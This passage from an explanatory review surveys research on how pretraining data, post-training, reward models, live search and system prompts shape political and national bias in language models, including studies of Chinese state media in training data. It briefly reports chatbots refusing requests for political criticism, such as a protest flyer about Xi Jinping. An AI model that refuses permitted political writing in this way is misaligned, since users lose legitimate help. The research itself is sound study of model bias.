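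OpenAI described the people who rated answers for an earlier assistant as mostly young and college-educated, which fits the shift away from the base models after post-training. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused it, since OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's assistant stayed close to the base models, so post-training does not always have this effect.

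Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found a similar shift between countries. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the French model Mistral from different stages of post-training, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion. Afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The models' answers also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

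The same researchers tested models on different dialects by having them guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to it. The base version of Mistral was right about 8% of the time for American, Nigerian and Indian players alike. After training on one set of example answers, its accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians.

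Post-training improved the model's performance on every dialect here but opened a gap between them. That gap may have come from pretraining. A base model that barely understands the game will do badly on every dialect, even if it knows American English much better than the others. Once post-training teaches it to play, that difference in knowledge can affect its scores.

Political tests can also leave unclear whether a model's lean comes from pretraining or post-training. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots and five base models. Most tests placed the chatbots left of centre and the base models near the middle. However, 42% of the base models' answers were unusable, and their scores were hard to distinguish from those of random answers. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive. A base model might already lean left, but tests might not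 detect it until post-training, even if politically neutral, teaches the model to answer coherently.

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) used methods that do not require a base model to answer a quiz. He had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then compared their phrases with those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model judge the politics of the recommendations, and scored the tone towards 290 people. On all three measures, base models leaned slightly left and chatbots leaned further left. This fits the finding that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its assistant. But incoherent writing by base models also weakens any lean these methods measure, so post-training may have added less than the comparison suggests.

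### Which part of post-training sets a stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) follows models during post-training. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two collections of example answers: WildChat, which contains people's real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that a model wrote. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

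Training the smallest Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. Both results match the training data, in which about 72% of WildChat's relevant answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

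The pretraining was identical in each comparison, so the example answers must have caused the difference. Example answers written by another model can also transfer that model's tendencies. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A developer that trains on another company's chatbot answers may therefore copy a skew even if none of its own raters are opinionated.

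Training on ranked answers usually changed stances less. In two popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style, not stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, but one training method raised support on climate questions by 27 points, more than training on Alpaca had raised it on immigration questions.

The researchers then made 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. When they rewarded the supportive answers, one training method raised support for immigration by 53 points and another left it unchanged. So ranked answers can change a model's politics if the rankings clearly favour one side and the training method allows a large change.

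### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out of their study. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both the base model and the examples used for fine-tuning, which here means training it to follow instructions. The experiment had five steps:

1. They chose two base models whose finished versions behaved differently. OLMo-7B's developers had fine-tuned it on a collection called Tulu-2, and Google had fine-tuned T5-11B on one called Flan.
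2. They fine-tuned each base model on both collections, which gave four combinations.
3. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings, to check how much the results varied by chance. This made 12 models.
4. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people also make. One test asks what share of something to allocate, with or without first mentioning 74%. A model is biased if the irrelevant number pulls its answer upwards.
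5. They treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models.

If the fine-tuning data were the main cause of the biases, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar biases, whichever base model they came from. If pretraining were the main cause, the similarity should instead be between models that share a base.

Models were more alike when they shared a base model than when they shared fine-tuning data. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases, a difference of about 11%. Models with the same fine-tuning data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for those with different data, a difference of about 4%. Grouping the models at random gave a difference of about 1%. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

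The base models also differed in design and size, so some of what the researchers attribute to pretraining may come from those differences rather than from the text. To save money, they trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter fine-tuning would leave more of the base model's behaviour in place, although the other versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had gone through full fine-tuning.

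The result is also consistent with *Value Drifts*. The example answers used in post-training often take a position on immigration but seldom teach a model to ignore an irrelevant number. Post-training may mostly affect the subjects its examples cover and leave the rest largely as it was after pretraining.

Ryan and colleagues' work on opinions about countries supports this explanation. They tested a reward model, the program that scores answers during post-training, by asking which country has the best flag and 553 similar questions. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll. But post-training did not pass this ranking on to the chatbot, whose own ranking stayed close to those of other models built on the same base, perhaps because such questions rarely came up in post-training.

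By this reasoning, a model's judgment about where people are smarter is more likely to come from pretraining than its position on immigration is. The evidence is mixed, though, since *It's the humans, not the data* attributed bias for or against countries to post-training.

Reward models can also introduce biases from pretraining, because developers usually build them from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used several reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The base models' own word probabilities differed in the same direction.

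When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma narrowed as they added data. It took roughly 100,000 ranked pairs of answers to offset most of the gap, and even that was not enough for models built on Qwen. Some apparent effects of post-training may therefore have begun in pretraining, though the researchers could not trace the preferences to particular text.

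### Why might training on facts produce a left lean?

Developers also train models to prefer true statements, which could have political side effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) built reward models by training three sizes of the open model Pythia on four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and claims based on Wikipedia. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-wing statements scored higher on average.

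The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that left-wing statements scored higher because they were more often true. That explanation is plausible for climate change, where a scientific question has become political. But the question of whether to support unions depends more on values than the question of what causes climate change, so accuracy should have produced a larger gap on climate. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the left-wing statement scored about 0.07 higher on climate change and 0.23 higher on labour unions. On the death penalty, the right-wing statement scored 0.15 higher.

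Fulay and colleagues tested whether political examples in the collections explained the lean. These made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after the researchers removed them. They also checked whether false statements and right-wing ones shared wording, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model using only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for one collection but not for the other three.

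Pretraining remains a possible source of the left-wing skew. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which has more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. If the most factual-sounding documents in the Pile also leaned left, a base model could learn to associate the two, and training it to reward truth would then lead it to reward left-wing statements too. The test statements may also contribute to the skew, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them and may have made the left-wing ones more convincing.

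Researchers could distinguish these last two explanations by training the reward models to prefer false statements. If the lean comes from an association between truth and left-wing views, it should reverse. If the left-wing statements are better written, they should still score higher.

### Reading Wikipedia while answering

Live search can add a slant without changing the model, because the software puts the fetched passages into the prompt. If a chatbot had fetched Croatian Wikipedia's article on the Jasenovac camp in 2019, it might have repeated the article's false account, even if its developers had excluded that edition from the training data. The answer could have changed the day after editors corrected the article. Testing the same model with search switched off would not have revealed the slant.

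The most detailed evidence comes from disputed territories. The BorderLines dataset, introduced in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), has questions about 251 of them in the languages of the countries that claim them, 49 languages in all. For example, a model might have to say whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, belongs to Spain or Morocco. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested models on these questions with no added passages, with ten Wikipedia passages in the language of the question, and with ten chosen from several languages.

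Consistency is the share of comparisons in which a model named the same country when asked in two different languages. Passages in the question's language reduced consistency from 79.9% to 77.2% for GPT-4o and from 78.6% to 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The same passages raised it from 64.2% to 74.3% for Command R, a model designed to use retrieved text. Passages from several languages raised Command R's consistency further, to 78.7%.

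The language of the Wikipedia articles given to a model therefore affects its answers, but adding the articles does not necessarily make the answers more slanted. A separate measure tracked how much the language of the question influenced the choice of country. On this measure, Command R's bias fell from 28.7 without passages to 12.2 with passages in one language and 5.9 with passages in several. GPT-4o-mini's bias fell from 23.6 without passages to 0.9 with passages in several languages.

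A model that awarded Ceuta to Spain in every language would score perfectly for consistency, whatever the merits of Morocco's claim, so the score doesn't measure fairness. Only about a fifth of the passages directly discussed who a territory belongs to, so the study may understate the effect of a clearly partisan article. Li and colleagues also found that models sometimes interpreted the same passages selectively to fit their own position, so training can still influence an answer when the chatbot has an article to read.

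The language of a question can affect a model's answer even without search. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked models factual questions about "your country", such as its name or dialling code. When asked in Chinese, Llama 3 gave the answer for China 53% of the time and for the United States 16%. Answering for China may be a sensible guess about where the user lives. On four disputes between China, Japan and Korea, the model's country of origin mattered more than the question's language. To isolate the effect of search, researchers need to keep the question in one language and change only the language of the articles.

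AI systems have also cited Grokipedia many times, but without the total number of citations it's unclear how much they depend on it. A citation doesn't prove that a system adopted the article's framing, since it may have taken only a date. Researchers could test whether the framing affects answers by replacing the fetched Grokipedia article with Wikipedia's article on the same subject and comparing the results.

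### Instructions and deliberate tuning

A developer can also place written instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. These might tell the chatbot to present both sides of a dispute or to avoid giving opinions. The developer can change them in minutes without retraining the model, so two audits of the same model a week apart may produce different results. The chatbot on a company's website may also have different instructions from those that apply when researchers connect to the model directly.

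Instructions do not always remove a skew. Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group they were imitating, but the improvement was similar for every group, so the models still represented some groups better than others. Those models are old, and newer ones respond strongly to a country's name.

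It is easy to fine-tune a model towards a political position. Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one on left-leaning magazines and authors, one on right-leaning ones, and one on writing that tries to combine both outlooks. The training data for all three also included answers that a model had generated for this purpose. On political tests, the first two scored on the intended sides and the third scored near the centre.

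The right-wing version needed only 6.8 million tokens, while Olmo 3's main pretraining mix is more than 800,000 times as large. The amount of text is therefore a poor guide to its influence when a model trains on it last. A central score is also ambiguous, because a model can get one by giving moderate answers or by giving strongly left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out.

Corrections can have side effects too. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples to improve its match with the five kinds of people it represented worst. This took less than 15 minutes and reduced the mismatch by 16.8%. But the groups it represented worst changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people. A developer that tests for balance only between American parties could miss a new lean in answers about India.

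### How to separate the causes

If a chatbot describes right-wing politicians less warmly than left-wing ones with similar records, a researcher can first repeat the questions with live search switched off. If the difference disappears, the fetched pages are the likely cause, and supplying different articles on the same politicians would test this. If it remains, the researcher can also remove the developer's instructions, where the company allows this. If the difference is still there, it probably comes from training.

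To separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, researchers need to train a model with and without Wikipedia, then post-train each version in two different ways, A and B. They should also replace the missing Wikipedia text with other material on the same subjects. The table shows made-up results, with the lean measured in points.

| Base model | After post-training A | After post-training B |
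|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia | 30 | 12 |
| Without Wikipedia | 26 | 8 |

In this example, Wikipedia adds 4 points with either post-training, and post-training A produces 18 points more lean than B, with or without Wikipedia. If the model without Wikipedia had scored 12 after post-training A instead of 26, Wikipedia would add 18 points with A but only 4 with B. Post-training A would then bring out a skew that B mostly suppresses, and neither cause alone would explain it.

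The researchers would need to repeat each combination several times, as Itzhak and colleagues did, because a difference of 4 points could be due to chance. Outsiders can run the search and instruction tests on many commercial chatbots. The training experiment requires either a developer's cooperation or a fully open model such as Olmo 3 and enough computing power to pretrain it twice.

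## Chinese state media: several kinds of evidence combined

Outsiders who suspect that a source slants the answers of ChatGPT or Claude can't retrain the model without it. Waight, Yang and colleagues instead combined six less direct studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026). The studies trace Chinese state media from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. Each study leaves room for other explanations, but the other five make some of these unlikely.

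Chinese state media's slant is easier to trace than Wikipedia's. There is little doubt which side a news article favours when the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripted it, whereas people disagree about whether Wikipedia is slanted at all. Many state media outlets also repeat the same wording, so researchers can search for it. Two of the team, Yang and Roberts, had earlier shown that embeddings from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia have different political associations.

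### State media in an open corpus

In the first study, researchers compared each of the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus based on Common Crawl, with two collections of state-coordinated text. One contained scripted news articles, and the other contained articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app.

A document matched if it shared enough five-word sequences with either collection, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the team's companion website. The team measured the overlap as the cosine similarity between counts of these sequences, with a threshold of 0.2. For example, a web page and a news article that each contain 100 different sequences match if they share at least 20, so a page can match even if most of its wording differs from the article's.

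About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was 24% among documents that mention the party's plenums, the meetings of its central committee.

The researchers point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state media on any website, but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. Those documents are about 0.2% of the Chinese text (0.12 × 1.64%), or about five times Wikipedia's share. Many developers also add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their corpus.

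The remaining 88% had spread to other parts of the web. Brandon Stewart, the study's corresponding author, describes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) how official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary pages until it seems like part of the general information environment. A developer who removed every known government and news site would miss most of this material.

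Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media by website in another open corpus, FineWeb-2, and found that state media sites supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages. The two corpora differ, but we would expect this method to give a lower figure because it misses reposts on other sites.

In some smaller languages, state media make up far more of the text, at 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. These figures include public broadcasters with editorial independence, so they don't measure propaganda. In Hausa, for example, state media supply 7.0% of pages, but almost all of these come from outlets that Li and colleagues class as independent.

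Finding state media in CulturaX does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it, since either company could have filtered it out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers filter Russian text by topic because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

The second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. The researchers used a statistical method to select 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase and asked them to continue it. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for the general phrases.

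*Memorization Evidence* counted how many single-character changes would turn the model's ending into the real one, and accepted the answer if this number, adjusted for length, was below 0.4. A 20-character ending could therefore need up to seven changes and still be accepted. Official language is formulaic, so a model might sometimes get this close by knowing the style without having memorised the sentence. But it would still need to have learned that style from official text or copies of it, so the companies probably had not removed all such material.

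This study doesn't show whether the memorised text affects the opinions in the models' output, because a model may be able to reproduce a slogan and still generate criticism of the government that wrote it.

### Training a model on scripted news

For the third study, the researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that they chose this model because its original training text contained little or no Chinese state media. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled media, or on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each copy questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a version that had been trained to follow instructions but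 had no extra pretraining.

After retraining on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted state news and then general web text.

Scripted news made the model more favourable to the government than general Chinese web text or unscripted news articles did. Neither extra Chinese text nor the style of Chinese news can therefore explain the effect alone. But scripted articles may discuss leaders and institutions more often than the other texts do. To separate slant from subject matter, the researchers would need a comparison set about the same people and events.

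When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it gave the more favourable answer that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". The researchers report this in their own article for Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, where they warn that the experiment probably overstates the effect because recently added documents have more influence on a model.

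The effect was weaker when the researchers asked in English. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that the effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, whose writing systems share tokens with the training text.

### The same question in Chinese and English

A model draws most heavily on Chinese text when asked a question in Chinese, so state media in a commercial model's training data should make its Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English ones. The fourth study tested this with 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, such as whether Mao Zedong was a good leader. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question was asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons.

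The figure for questions about other countries was 52.8%, which the researchers found was no different from chance. So the result is not simply due to GPT-3.5 being more polite or positive in Chinese.

The fifth study used 822 political questions from WildChat that real people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. The researchers translated them into English and again compared the answers in the two languages. Using real questions makes it less likely that the result depended on the researchers' own wording. The table combines results for the two studies from the researchers, from Osmonbekov and from *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

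| Model | Questions | Judge | Chinese answer more favourable to China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Researchers' | Nine people | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Researchers' | GPT-4o | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | Researchers' | GPT-4o | 84.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Researchers' | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Researchers' | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Real users' | Claude 3 Opus | almost 75 |
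| GPT-4o | Real users' | GPT-4o | about 68 |

The human judges and GPT-4o gave similar results for GPT-3.5, which is some reassurance about using models as judges. However, the two highest figures come from models judging their own answers, so they are less trustworthy.

These comparisons show that the language matters, but not why. Post-training could differ between Chinese and English, perhaps because the raters have different views or because developers are wary of Chinese law. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those involving freer countries. When Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, its response included a note that such criticism could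 be illegal in China. A model can therefore be less critical of a government because of what it has learned about the law, without having learned to make the government's arguments.

Chinese internet users may also sincerely praise their government more than foreigners do, though censorship affects which of their opinions remain online. The comparison doesn't show which answer is more accurate, because if English text is unfairly hostile to China, even a fair Chinese answer would be more favourable than the English one. The training experiment supports the view that state media contribute to the difference, but not that they cause all of it.

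When a chatbot uses live search, the web pages it fetches may add to the difference. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims favourable to China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute this gap to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. Ten claims are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

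### Governments in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern is specific to China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, so that the country's media were likely to supply much of the text in that language. They asked models in that language and in English about each country's leaders and institutions, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

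The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in that country's language was the more favourable one. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that, for Claude 3 Sonnet, this happened in 75% of comparisons for countries in the worst category of the press freedom index and 54% for those in the best.

This makes it unlikely that the Chinese result comes only from something peculiar to Chinese or to China's relations with the United States. But the researchers stress that this evidence is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also tend to get more hostile coverage in English, which would widen the gap even if state media did not affect answers in the local language. Some of these countries' languages, such as Turkmen, also have little text online, and models may give blander or less accurate answers in them.

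The press freedom index measures how freely journalists can work, which is only an indirect measure of how much state media a model learned from. A more direct test would use Li and colleagues' estimates of the share of text in each language that comes from government-controlled outlets.

### The same tests on newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and companies had retired most of the models by then, so the researchers repeated the audits and the phrase test on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model they audited still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, press freedom had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) with how often the local-language answer was more favourable.

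The newer models also completed more of the state media phrases than the older ones. Larger models tend to memorise more text of every kind, so this doesn't show that developers are using more state media. The researchers also told the newer models, but not the older ones, to continue the text without commentary.

To improve the audits, they had a panel of six models judge most of the answers, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own answers. They left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original studies, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a model that refused more often in English could appear to favour the government in Chinese. But this removed a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the test across countries, and the remaining questions may not be typical.

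Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a bias present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, but *Model Audit* reports that its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing the political system in the party's own phrase as "whole-process people's democracy". When the researchers compared different models in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China.

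The repetition does not strengthen the evidence that state media cause the difference, because the companion website still uses Llama 2 for the training experiment. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers also say it is unclear whether future models will be as sensitive to state media. The researchers have found no evidence that governments set out to influence the models, but think that governments now have a reason to try.

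### How far does this apply to Wikipedia?

These studies show that a political slant in ordinary web text can change a model's answers, which makes it more plausible that Wikipedia's slant could affect models. But nobody seems to have published an equally complete chain of evidence for Wikipedia or Western-centred web text.

Chinese state media also have advantages over Wikipedia in shaping language models. The state coordinates the message, many outlets repeat it in nearly the same words, and censors remove much of the competing text. Wikipedia's editors argue in public, and an English-language model also learns from newspapers, blogs and forums that contradict them. A mild slant in Wikipedia's wording could therefore have far less effect than scripted news.

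Coverage imbalance differs even more from the Chinese case. A researcher can search a corpus for a party slogan, but can't find missing articles about a town in Chad by searching for a phrase. Comparing a model's answers across languages wouldn't reliably detect a Western bias either. If its Arabic and English answers both centre on Europe, the difference between them will be small, as it was for DeepSeek's answers about China.

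Li and colleagues compared Wikipedia and state media more directly by giving models articles from each to read while answering questions about disputed territories. Wikipedia articles made the models' English answers more accurate in seven of eight tests, while state media articles made them less accurate in eight of sixteen and more accurate in only two. But the researchers judged accuracy against Wikipedia, which gave its articles an advantage. Answers in different languages diverged most when the models read English-language state media from the country associated with the question's language, which is a better sign of slant than the accuracy results.

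Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in a large English web corpus in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share has risen sharply since late 2024, mainly because independent state outlets blocked crawlers rather than because propaganda increased. State media of both kinds still made up only about 0.2% of all English pages. However, if reputable publishers keep blocking crawlers, Wikipedia may become a larger share of the edited text that remains.

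Researchers could adapt the first Chinese study to Wikipedia by searching an open corpus for passages, from any website, that overlap with Wikipedia articles. This would give a fairer comparison with state media than counting pages from Wikipedia's own site.
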